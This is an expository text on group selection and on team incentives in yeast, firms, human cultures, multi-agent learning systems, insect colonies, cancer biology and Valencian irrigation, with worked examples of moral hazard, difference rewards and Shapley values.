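The clusters' average volume rose about 20,000-fold. They went from weaker than gelatin to about as tough as wood, mainly because longer cells let the branches wrap around one another. A cluster now holds together even after some of the bonds between its cells break. In direct competition under the daily routine, the evolved yeast rose from 52% to 99.9% of the population in three days. The ten populations that could use oxygen stayed microscopic, since cells deep inside a large cluster get little of it.

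Bozdag and colleagues also tested whether the giant clusters were still clonal. They grew red and green yeast together for five rounds, and all 70 clusters they examined had only one colour. But when they packed the two kinds together on a solid surface before returning them to liquid, 31 of 101 clusters contained both colours, compared with 1 of 110 for the ancestor. Outside a well-shaken tube, the tangling that makes a cluster tough might also let unrelated cells in.

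In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the populations to 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. In all ten, yeast with a doubled genome took over within 50 days. Doubling makes cells bigger and longer, which makes clusters bigger. Yeast in other experiments usually loses the extra chromosomes within a few hundred generations, but these populations kept them for the next 950 days. When Tong and colleagues moved the evolved yeast to agar plates, where small clusters do better, 22 of 40 populations lost some of the extra DNA. Selection on the size of the group had been preserving the doubled genome in its cells, which is otherwise unstable.

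Large clusters can also feed their inner cells without blood vessels. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* found that as a big enough cluster uses up nutrients, it changes the density of the liquid around it, which creates a current that brings in more nutrients. By April 2025 the experiment had passed 1,500 days and about 7,500 generations, according to Bozdag, who started it.

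#### What the yeast can show

*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports a more direct test of clonal growth, comparing snowflake yeast with a strain that differed in only two genes and whose cells gathered into clumps. Researchers kept 20 populations of each for 24 weeks, selecting every day for fast growth and fast settling. The gathering yeast improved mainly because its cells grew faster, while the snowflake yeast improved mainly through traits of the cluster. We would expect this from the Price equation, since clumps that mix many lineages differ less from one another.

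Clusters don't always drive out single cells. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports another experiment, which used a similar routine on *Kluyveromyces lactis*, a dairy yeast whose ancestors split from those of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Clusters appeared in all ten populations within about 70 generations, but single-celled free-riders persisted alongside them.

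Yeast may also be an unusually easy case. *Aspects of Multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae Yeast* cautions that its distant ancestors were multicellular, so the experiments may have revived an old ability instead of creating a new one. Clusters may also spread because of some other advantage that happens to come with being multicellular. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* found that, among yeast lacking a second gene that helps control cell division, snowflakes outcompeted single cells in cultures that the researchers only grew and diluted. The long experiment shows how far selection among groups can go when somebody discards the smallest groups every day, but not how often similar selection occurs in nature.

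### Selection among firms

Firms also compete, and many fail. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) compared a firm's routines, such as how it schedules work or trains new staff, to genes. Good routines make a firm grow, and bad ones make it shrink or close. But a firm doesn't hold on to its members the way a body holds on to its cells, or have the same control over who can use its routines.

Movement between groups weakens selection among them. In the two-group example, suppose a tenth of each group swaps places with members of the other before anyone reproduces. The shares of cooperators become 74% and 26%, r falls to 0.23, and cooperation still spreads. If a fifth swap, the shares become 68% and 32%, r falls to 0.13, and cooperation declines. It isn't unusual for a firm to lose a fifth of its staff each year, but the firm can stay distinctive if newcomers adopt its habits, whereas migrating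 organisms keep their genes.

Copying can help good practices spread without any firm failing. If a rival sees that the bicycle firm checks every weld before painting, it can start doing the same next week. And when the bicycle firm goes bankrupt, its welders take their habits, good and bad, to other jobs. They therefore have far less at stake in the firm's survival than a heart cell, which dies with the body, has in the body's. Some firms try to tie their workers' fate more closely to their own by giving them a share of the profits.

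Economists have measured selection among businesses using a calculation much like Price's, which divides an industry's productivity growth into improvement within businesses and the replacement of some businesses by others. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from more productive shops opening and less productive ones closing. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains, which come closer than most firms to reproducing because they open copies of shops they already run.

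A field experiment in India shows how slowly selection and copying can work elsewhere. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) studied large textile plants near Mumbai, many of which lacked practices standard in other countries, such as regular maintenance and records of why machines broke down. The researchers gave five months of free consulting to randomly chosen firms, covering 14 plants, while six comparison plants got only a one-month diagnosis. Productivity in the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year.

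The consultants had room to improve the firms because better practices hadn't spread automatically. Many owners hadn't heard of the practices or didn't believe they would be profitable. High tariffs protected badly run firms from foreign competitors. Well-run firms didn't expand to replace them either, partly because owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family. A firm's size therefore depended on how many male relatives could help run it.

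Bloom and three of his colleagues returned about eight years after the experiment. The plants had dropped roughly half the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but there was little sign that they had spread between firms. A profitable practice can thus go for years without nearby firms copying it, whereas the less fit yeast had almost vanished in three days. But the study covered only 17 firms in one protected industry, so it doesn't show that competition is generally this weak.

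### The dispute over cultural group selection

Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and others think that selection among groups helps explain why people cooperate with so many non-relatives. In what they call cultural group selection, groups with better customs grow, conquer their neighbours or attract migrants and imitators, and their customs spread. A woman who marries into the village with the canal brings her genes, but she may adopt her neighbours' rules for sharing water. Villages can therefore have different customs even if their people are genetically almost the same.

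Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) estimated the size of this effect for neighbouring countries. Differences between countries accounted for about 0.5% of genetic variation but about 8% of the variation in people's answers to a survey of values. These fractions serve as r in Hamilton's rule, so helping the group spreads only when the group gains more than 200 times what the helper loses if r is 0.005, as for genes, or more than 12.5 times if r is 0.08, as for values. This makes selection on customs much more plausible than selection on genes, but survey answers may differ because of countries' laws or wealth, not just because people learn different customs from their elders.

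Selection among groups also requires some groups to fail. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) looked through anthropologists' records from New Guinea and estimated that between about 2% and 31% of local groups disappeared in each generation. The members usually scattered and joined other groups, and seldom all died. The researchers calculated that at these rates a useful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread, so this form of selection can't explain rapid social change. Copying successful neighbours could be faster, although the Indian plants show that people don't always do it.

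The psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) thinks the idea of group selection adds nothing to the history of cultures. He shares Nejad Kourki's doubt that societies reproduce as units, and notes that people often design customs, whereas mutations are blind. He explains human generosity mainly by what individuals gain from it, such as a good reputation or favours in return, and points out that leaders often force people to make sacrifices for the group.

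Whether selection among groups is needed to explain a custom depends largely on how much following it goes against people's own interests. If a new plough doubles the harvest of every farmer who uses it, farmers will adopt it out of self-interest, and selection among villages isn't needed to explain its spread. Such selection is more likely to explain unpaid work on the canal, at least until the village fines those who don't turn up. We then have to explain why anyone takes the trouble to enforce the fines.

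Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele (2018) looked for effects of group competition in modern workplaces. Americans reported more trust in other people after their states opened banking to more competition, which tended to make other industries more competitive too. German workers also became more trusting when they moved to more competitive industries. The researchers suggest that competition drives firms whose staff don't cooperate out of business, so more people work in places with cooperative habits. This would be cultural group selection happening within a few years and without deaths. But firms under pressure may also train, choose or pay their staff differently, and data on trust alone can't separate these explanations.

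## Paying each member for its contribution

A welder who could leave for a rival firm tomorrow may still work hard today if his pay depends on how much he adds, but that can be hard to measure. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz imagined two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks together. No one can tell from the total weight loaded how much each man lifted. A man who eases off enjoys all of the rest and bears only part of the loss in output, so both are likely to ease off. Economists call this moral hazard. Alchian and Demsetz thought that firms exist largely to deal with it. One person specializes in watching the others work, and she watches carefully because she keeps whatever is left after paying them.

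### Sharing out everything the team produces

Monitoring how hard each member of a team works is expensive. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) studied what a team can achieve when its members can't observe one another's effort.

Two partners own a repair shop. Their output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs the partner who makes it e²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. Their surplus, which is output minus the cost of effort, is highest when each gives 1, because any effort beyond that costs more than it produces. Output is then 2, the efforts cost 0.5 each, and the surplus is 1. But if the partners split the output equally, each keeps only half of what his extra effort produces, so he stops at 0.5. Output falls to 1, the efforts cost 0.125 each, and the surplus is 0.75.

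When n partners share output equally, each keeps 1/n of what they add and so puts in an effort of 1/n. The total surplus is 1 − 1/(2n), while the largest possible surplus is n/2.

| Partners | Effort of each | Total output | Total surplus | Surplus with full effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 50 |

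A hundred partners together produce no more than one person working alone. The farmers with the silted canal had the same problem, except that each farmer could gain only by contributing nothing, while each partner contributes a little.

Unequal shares don't help. If one partner gets 80% of the output and the other 20%, they give 0.8 and 0.2, and the surplus drops to 0.66. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the whole output can make full effort stable. Calculus shows this for smooth rules, and Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof that also covers rules with sudden jumps. If two partners produce 1.9 instead of 2, either could have caused the shortfall by giving 0.9, which would have saved him 0.095. Nobody knows which one did it, so the rule has to cut each partner's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 altogether. But partners who share out the whole output can lose only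 the missing 0.1 between them.

### A target and someone to keep the money

The partners can get full effort if they are willing to lose more than the shortfall in output. Under one such rule, each gets 1 if output reaches 2, and otherwise both get nothing. A partner who expects the other to give 1 comes out 0.5 ahead if he also gives 1, and is paid nothing if he gives less.

The threat isn't believable if the partners have to carry it out themselves. Once they have produced 1.9, both would rather share it than throw it away, and if they foresee this, they will slack. Somebody outside the team must therefore have the right to keep the forfeited output. Holmström saw this as a new role for a firm's owner, who, unlike the owner in Alchian and Demsetz, doesn't have to monitor the team. He also saw it as a reason why firms that partly separate ownership from labour should have an advantage over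 partnerships.

However, she profits when the team fails, as Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in 1984. In the example, she gets nothing if the team hits its target. If she secretly pays one partner 1.1 to give only 0.9, the team misses the target and she keeps the output of 1.9. She makes 0.8, and the other partner has worked for nothing.

The target rule has other weaknesses. If each partner expects the other to do nothing, neither will work, because reaching the target alone would cost 2 and pay 1. One partner could also give 0.6 and leave the other to give 1.4. The other would go along, because that costs him 0.98 and earns him 1. In practice, output also depends partly on luck, so two hard-working partners could lose all their pay because of a week of rain. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) adds that people manipulate targets. A saleswoman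 who has already earned her monthly bonus, or can no longer reach it, may push sales into the next month. A fixed commission on every sale gives her no reason to do this.

Some schemes need no outsider, such as the "massacre" contract in Rasmusen (1987), *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, which punishes every member but one when output is low. If the member spared is chosen at random, the average member loses no more than the shortfall, but people who strongly dislike risk will work hard to avoid the draw. The contract gives no added incentive to members who care only about their average pay.

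Another scheme makes teams compete. Imagine two repair shops with two partners each, where the shop that produces less pays the other 1 for every unit of the difference. A partner who adds one unit of output gets half of it, plus half of the 1 his shop gains from the transfer, so he receives the full value of his extra effort. If everyone gives 1, neither shop pays the other. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* reports a laboratory test of such a scheme, in which contributions came close to the ideal when the experimenters chose suitable payments. Real shops, though, might find it easier to hinder their rival than to work harder.

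Actual teams don't always slack as much as the model predicts. Barton Hamilton, Jack Nickerson and Hideo Owan (2003) studied a Californian clothing factory whose workers moved from individual pay per piece to teams that shared a group rate. Productivity rose by about 14% on average, even after allowing for abler workers joining the teams. Workers in a team can teach one another, help wherever unfinished clothes pile up, and see who isn't trying. But free-riding can still be costly. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* used payroll records from a copper mine that paid its teams a bonus, and compared what the mine earned under this scheme with what it could have earned if it had known everyone's effort. Incentive problems and free-riding explained about two-thirds of the gap, and the simple form of the bonus explained the rest. These shares are estimates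 from a model of the miners' behaviour, since nobody measured their effort directly.

### Strong rewards and neglected tasks

Even when a firm can measure one person's output, it usually can't measure everything that matters. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that the firm may then do best to pay no bonus.

Suppose a welder is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he spends the time. His manager asks him to spend six hours welding frames and two checking them for hidden cracks, and he agrees. The firm can count frames but can't tell how carefully he checks them, so it introduces a bonus for each frame. Every hour of checking now costs him money. He stops checking, works longer and makes far more frames, some of which later snap and ruin the firm's reputation.

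Holmström and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best contract of this simple kind if the unmeasured task is essential, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other, and the worker will do some work without a bonus. This holds even if he doesn't mind risk. They use the result to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although the completion date is easy to check. The homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which are much harder to write into a contract. The argument weakens if one task makes the other easier, because a bonus for the measured task can then increase work on both.

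Holmström's lecture gives examples of what can go wrong. Under pressure to meet sales goals, some managers at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools came under pressure over test results, an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools. Both cases involved fraud, but the multitask model also predicts that honest teachers will spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

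A firm can respond by weakening the bonus, or by putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. It can also let the worker own the asset he might otherwise neglect. Holmström and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. The franchisee can safely have a strong incentive to sell, because he also loses if the restaurant's reputation or equipment suffers.

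Strong incentives can work very well when mistakes are easy to trace. Edward Lazear (2000) studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, when it switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people doing more, and much of the rest from attracting and keeping faster workers. A given worker's pay rose by about 10%. Safelite knew who had fitted each windscreen and made that person redo a faulty job without pay, so workers had a reason not to rush. A firm that builds bridges couldn't use this scheme, because faults in a bridge may take decades to appear.

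### The difference reward

Engineers who build groups of learning programs have to solve the credit assignment problem, which means working out how much each member's action contributed to the group's result. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed one approach in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* and later papers. A member's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, but with member i absent or taking a default action)

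where G is the group's result. Wolpert and Tumer also call this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born.

Three couriers, Ann, Ben and Cal, serve three districts. The group's result is the number of districts with at least one courier. Ann and Ben are in the north, Cal is in the east, and nobody is in the west, so the result is 2.

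| | Shared reward | Result without this courier | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (north) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben (north) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cal (east) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If Ann moves to the west, the result rises to 3 and her difference reward rises from 0 to 1. When only she changes her action, she always gains exactly as much as the group does, because the part subtracted from the result doesn't depend on her action. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward like this "factored", meaning that a member can raise its own reward by changing its action only if the change also raises the group's result.

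The shared reward is aligned too, but it is less sensitive to a courier's own action. Sensitivity, which Wolpert and Tumer call "learnability", is how strongly a reward responds to the member's own action compared with everyone else's. When Ann moves west, Cal's shared reward jumps from 2 to 3, while his difference reward stays at 1. Cal did nothing to cause the jump, but he may wrongly credit something he tried at that moment. In a group of 100 couriers, the shared reward would change constantly for reasons unrelated to him.

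Alignment doesn't guarantee that members coordinate. Ann and Ben can each gain by moving west, but if they move at the same time they will be duplicates again.

In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert simulated a group of measuring devices, each with its own fixed error. A program for each device decided whether to include its reading in the group's average, so that the errors would cancel. Tumer and Wolpert tested several ways of rewarding these programs. With 100 devices, programs that shared one reward had difficulty learning. The best results came from a variant of the difference reward that compares a member's action with the average over all the actions it could have taken. With 1,000 devices, this variant outperformed a simple search by a factor of up to 20. Programs given the ordinary difference reward, which uses a different comparison,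 made much less use of the extra devices.

### Estimating credit in practice

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs at once by making each more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. To compute a difference reward, an engineer needs to know what would have happened if a program had acted differently. One way is to train another program, a critic, to predict it. In a well-known method called COMA, the critic predicts the team's result for each action that an agent could take. The agent's credit is

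credit = predicted result of its action − average predicted result over all its possible actions

with the average weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each one. Other methods, *CASI* (2026) explains, build an assumption about the team into the learning. VDN treats the team's value as a sum of one number per agent, while QMIX assumes only that the team's value never falls when an agent's number rises.

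*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested whether a COMA-style critic correctly estimates each agent's contribution. Eight agents, representing hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, fight a simulated fire on a grid. The simulator can return to any moment and run it again with the same random events, such as where the flames jump. Removing one agent's action and replaying a single step therefore shows exactly how much burning that action prevented. An agent that treats the same ground in the same way as a teammate gets 0 credit.

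Agents trained on this difference reward finished with an average burn score (lower is better) of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for agents that shared one reward, and did better in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds. They also did better in all eight pairs than agents rewarded for treating ground on or next to the flames regardless of what their teammates were doing. Agents trained on credit from the critic did no better than those that shared one reward.

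The critics' predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the team's results, but they overstated the credit for individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42. This can happen because luck affects a fire far more than one crew does. If the wind can change the result by 20 points and a crew's choice changes it by 0.1, a critic that is off by 1 point predicts the result well, but its error is ten times the effect of the crew's choice. For one critic, Moghaddasi replayed each action to the end of the fire 256 times, and the results were still too noisy to rank an agent's actions.

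Teams of language models are often easier to replay, because their members communicate in writing. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message in a recorded conversation with an alternative and let the rest of the team finish the task again. They tested this on a pair of agents, one writing a plan and the other solving a maths problem. With four reruns per alternative, their ranking of messages correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 reruns. Two such references correlated with each other at 0.73, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29.

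Chen and colleagues also found a problem with removing a member altogether. A solver that expects a plan but gets a blank message may do badly just because it would hardly ever meet that situation. This distorts comparisons between the planner's credit and another agent's, though it doesn't affect the ranking of the planner's possible messages. An ordinary alternative message is therefore a better comparison than a blank one.

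Some newer methods instead ask a language model to judge how much credit each agent deserves. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one in which the model reads the whole conversation and writes an assessment of each agent, and another in which it writes a program to compute their scores. These methods take little compute, but a plausible assessment can be as wrong as a critic's, and only a replay would reveal the error.

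### When members need one another

Two people can lift a crate worth 10 that neither could lift alone. If either is missing, the result is 0, so each has a difference reward of 10, for a total of 20. An employer who paid these rewards in money would lose 10. In the courier example, the rewards add up to 1, although the group achieved 2. Such a mismatch hardly matters for a program in training, because its reward is only a number that nobody has to fund.

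Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always add up to the group's total. Each member's value is the amount by which the result rises when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. The two lifters get 5 each. Cal gets 1, and Ann and Ben get 0.5 each, because whichever of them joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing.

This looks fairer, but it sacrifices alignment. Suppose serving the empty western district is worth only 0.4. If Ann moves there, the group's result rises from 2 to 2.4. Her difference reward rises from 0 to 0.4, so she would move if she were paid that way. But her Shapley value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so she would stay if she were paid that instead. Perhaps for a related reason, *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) found that Shapley-style credit in teams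 of language models tended to reward messages that built consensus more than the steps that decided the answer. The paper recommends difference rewards by default, and Shapley values when fairness matters most and the budget allows.

Difference rewards can fail when a task needs several members at once. If a crate takes three people to lift and only one turns up, her absence would change nothing, so she gets 0 and learns not to come. D++, a method Moghaddasi describes, adds imaginary copies of the member and measures how the result would change. Adding two copies of her would be enough to lift the crate, so she gets some credit for being there.

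People who share their output can benefit from depending on one another. Suppose the repair shop's output is twice the smaller of the partners' efforts, because one removes wheels and the other repairs them. If one partner gives 1, the other loses a full unit of income for each unit of effort he holds back, so equal shares are enough to make him give 1 too. Holmström's theorem doesn't apply here, since it assumes that either partner can raise output alone. However, if each expects the other to give only 0.3, both will give 0.3. Close dependence can also make slackers easier to identify. In an example from Rauh (2018), a factory produces pins without sharp points, and if the work is clearly divided, the manager presumably knows who is responsible. But a restaurant manager may not know whether the food or the service drove customers away.

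### What each method has to observe

| Method | What somebody has to observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Total output | Each member gains only 1/n of what he adds |
| Target with forfeits | Total output, and what full effort would produce | Luck, and an owner who gains from failure |
| Pay per piece | Each member's own output | Neglect of unmeasured tasks and of teammates |
| Difference reward | The result with and without each member's action | Rewards don't add up to the total |
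| Shapley value | The result for every possible subgroup | Cost, and weaker alignment |
| Learned critic | Many past actions and results | Good predictions can hide wrong credit |

As a team grows, the number of observations needed rises much faster for exact Shapley values than for difference rewards. Difference rewards require one extra run per member, so a team of 10 needs 10. Exact Shapley values require the result of every subgroup, which for the same team means 1,024, counting the empty one, so researchers usually estimate them from a sample.

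Chen and colleagues' method of replaying a team's work is also exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the system can draw any random part afresh. If an agent has sent an email or changed a website, the researchers may be unable to restore the world to its earlier state. Most employers are always in this position. The bicycle firm can't rerun last Tuesday without its head welder. It can only compare the days when he was ill with the days when he wasn't, and the flu that kept him away may also have kept customers at home.

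## Detecting and restraining members who work against the group

A bonus may make the bicycle firm's cashier work harder, but it won't stop her from stealing from the till if nobody ever counts the money. Most groups therefore rely partly on policing, which is action by members or institutions that detects, blocks or punishes behaviour that benefits a member but harms the group. Somebody has to notice the behaviour, judge whether it breaks a rule and punish it, and they need a reason to do this work. In the village with the canal, a large enough fine would get every selfish farmer to contribute. But whoever collects the fine makes enemies, and a farmer who leaves the job to his neighbours gets just as much water. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

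### Why honeybees eat one another's eggs

Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Few of these eggs survive, because other workers find and eat them. They do this because of how closely they are related to the males the colony could raise.

| Males the queen mated with | Worker's relatedness to her own son | To the queen's son | To another worker's son, on average |
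|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so most workers are half-sisters. Each worker would do best to lay eggs herself and stop all the others from laying. If the queen has mated only once, workers are more closely related to their sisters' sons than to the queen's, so relatedness gives them no reason to stop each other from laying. The queen still has a reason to stop them, because she is twice as closely related to her own sons as to her grandsons.

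Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay if nobody policed them. A worker that lays eggs replaces some of the colony's males with her own sons, but the colony loses her labour. In a large colony, the gain and the loss balance when the share of workers that lay is

(1 − r) / (1 + r)

where r is the relatedness among workers. It is 0.75 if the queen mated once and 0.3 if she mated with ten males, so the shares are 14% and 54%. Kinship alone would therefore leave about half of all honeybee workers laying eggs.

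Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp to see whether policing accounts for the difference. They measured its effectiveness by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's, and dissected workers to find out how many had active ovaries. Four of the ten species show the range:

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Laying workers, with a queen | Laying workers, without a queen |
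|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). More closely related workers laid more eggs in colonies with a queen. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, they laid fewer, as Hamilton's rule predicts. So kinship does discourage workers from laying, but in a normal colony the threat to their eggs matters more.

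Ten species is a small sample, and the honeybee and the paper wasp are extreme cases. But the pattern also holds loosely among the eight species between them, and it remained after correcting for shared ancestry. Comparing colonies with and without a queen helps because it holds the species constant, although losing a queen surely changes more than policing.

Eating a worker bee's egg wastes the effort she spent laying it but doesn't hurt her. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) showed with a model that this waste leads natural selection to favour workers that don't try to lay, without any bee having to learn to fear punishment.

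Biologists disagree about how much relatedness explains why workers police one another. In a survey of 90 species that Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe, workers' sons made up 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to one another's. An earlier analysis of 50 species had found no such effect, and hornet workers police efficiently even though their queens usually mate once. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* describes a species whose workers begin policing only when the colony is large, although relatedness stays the same. Policing may also have other benefits, such as making potential egg-layers keep working.

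Members also evolve ways to evade policing. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other bees leave alone, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their queen, who does much of the policing.

Acting late is also wasteful. Honeybee workers prevent most larvae from becoming queens by underfeeding them. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* grow up in identical sealed cells, so workers can't ration their food. Up to 20% of the females become queens, though a colony needs only one or two a year, and the workers kill the surplus queens.

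### Cancer and the body's checks

Starting each generation from a single cell removes most of what an animal's cells could fight over. But a body makes billions of new cells every day, and some have mutations that make them multiply when they shouldn't. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, call this cheating, by which they mean only that a cell breaks the body's shared rules and leaves more descendants as a result. (Other biologists describe cancer as a breakdown of communication between cells.)

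The earliest checks happen inside the cell. Before the cell divides, proteins test its DNA for damage at several points, called checkpoints. If they find any, a protein called p53 can halt division while the cell makes repairs, or start programmed cell death, in which the cell takes itself apart. A cell that destroys itself loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because its neighbours are clones. Immune cells provide an outside check by killing cells that display abnormal proteins.

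The detector is vulnerable because a mutation can disable it in the same cell it should stop. Most human cancers have mutations in *TP53*, the gene for p53. People born with one working copy instead of two have a lifetime cancer risk above 90%, according to *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues, 2015).

Mutant cells that escape these checks compete with their neighbours. Suppose the descendants of one skin cell increase by 2% a week, while normal cells only replace themselves. After ten years there are about 30,000 descendants, any of which may acquire another mutation that speeds up its growth further. This is natural selection within one body, and it favours the cells that multiply fastest now, even if their growth later kills the body.

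Such competition is normal. *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (Martincorena, 2019) explains that as people age, clones with mutations in well-known cancer genes spread through healthy skin and the lining of the oesophagus. *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer* reports that in sun-exposed eyelid skin, 18% to 32% of normal cells carried mutations of this kind that selection had favoured. Hardly any of these cells will ever form a tumour, so later checks must catch most of what earlier ones miss. Policing can also benefit tumours. Aktipis and colleagues note that the inflammation immune cells cause often helps a tumour grow.

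#### Why elephants don't all die of cancer

Elephants seem to die of cancer less often than people do, although they have about 100 times as many cells. Abegglen and colleagues examined records of 644 deaths of captive elephants and estimated that cancer caused about 5%, compared with 11% to 25% of human deaths. If a person has a 20% chance of getting cancer, and each elephant cell were as likely to become cancerous as each human cell, an elephant's chance of avoiding cancer would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out this sort of mismatch between cell number and cancer risk in the 1970s, and biologists call it Peto's paradox.

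Fairly small improvements in policing could offset the added cancer risk from a large animal's extra cells, because a cancer usually needs several mutations in the same cell. Abegglen and colleagues calculated that an elephant could offset its extra cells with a mutation rate 2.17 times lower. If a cancer needs six mutations, for example, the lower rate makes it about 2.17⁶, or roughly 100, times less likely to start in any given cell.

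Elephants may instead kill more of their damaged cells. They have about 20 times as many copies of *TP53* as people do. When Abegglen and colleagues exposed white blood cells to radiation, 14.6% of the elephant cells self-destructed, compared with 7.2% of cells from healthy people and 2.7% of cells from people with only one working copy of the gene. All the elephant cells in that comparison came from one animal, which the researchers tested three times.

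It is also unclear how the extra copies work. *TP53 copy number expansion is associated with the evolution of increased body size* found that the copies appeared in elephants' ancestors at about the same time as large bodies, and that they make cells more sensitive to DNA damage. The original gene switches other genes on and off directly, but the copies don't seem to.

Biologists disagree about whether Peto's paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 species and found that larger ones get more cancer. Asian elephants had less than expected, but not exceptionally little. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that a modest rise with size leaves the puzzle in place, because Peto never claimed that size makes no difference. He observed that people have 1,000 times as many cells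 as mice and live 30 times as long, but don't get thousands of times more cancer.

This reply is convincing about what needs explaining, but the data are poor. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed several of the main datasets and found weak links between body size and cancer that often changed with the number of animals examined. Most records come from zoos, where animals eat, exercise and die differently from those in the wild. Estimates of the share of Asian elephants with malignant tumours range from 0.4% to 14.6%.

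Killing suspect cells can also harm the organism. In 2002, Stuart Tyner and colleagues described mice with overactive p53 that developed few tumours but aged early and died sooner than normal mice. The same year, Isabel García-Cao and colleagues gave mice an extra copy of the p53 gene under its normal controls, and these mice resisted cancer without ageing early. The harm therefore seems to come from policing cells when nothing is wrong.

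### Sharing water in Valencia

Human groups have no equivalent of p53, so their members have to watch one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities do this in *Governing the Commons* (1990). One of her cases was Valencia in Spain, where farmers have shared the water of the River Turia for centuries. Eighty-four farmers served by two of the canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules.

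On each canal, farmers take water in a fixed order. Each can take what his crops need, provided he doesn't waste it, and if he misses his turn he waits for the next round. This makes cheating easy to detect. The next farmer in line is waiting at his own gate, so he is likely to notice if his neighbour takes too long, and he has a reason to complain because he loses water to the delay. The canals also have paid guards.

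On Thursdays, the canals' elected heads hold a court outside the cathedral. They hear both sides and decide at once, and the head of the canal involved takes no part in the decision.

Ostrom compared long-lived arrangements like this one with others that had failed, and drew out eight design principles.

| Ostrom's principle | How Valencia follows it |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The right to water belongs to particular plots of land |
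| Rules that fit local conditions and share costs fairly | Water and upkeep both depend on how much land a farmer has, and the rules change in a drought |
| Users help make the rules | Farmers on each canal meet and elect its officers |
| Monitoring by users or people who answer to them | Guards, and the next farmer in line |
| Sanctions that start small and rise | Modest fines that depend on how serious the offence is |
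| Cheap ways to settle disputes | The weekly court |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organize | Successive governments have let the court stand |
| Larger systems consist of nested layers | Each canal runs itself, and the court joins them |

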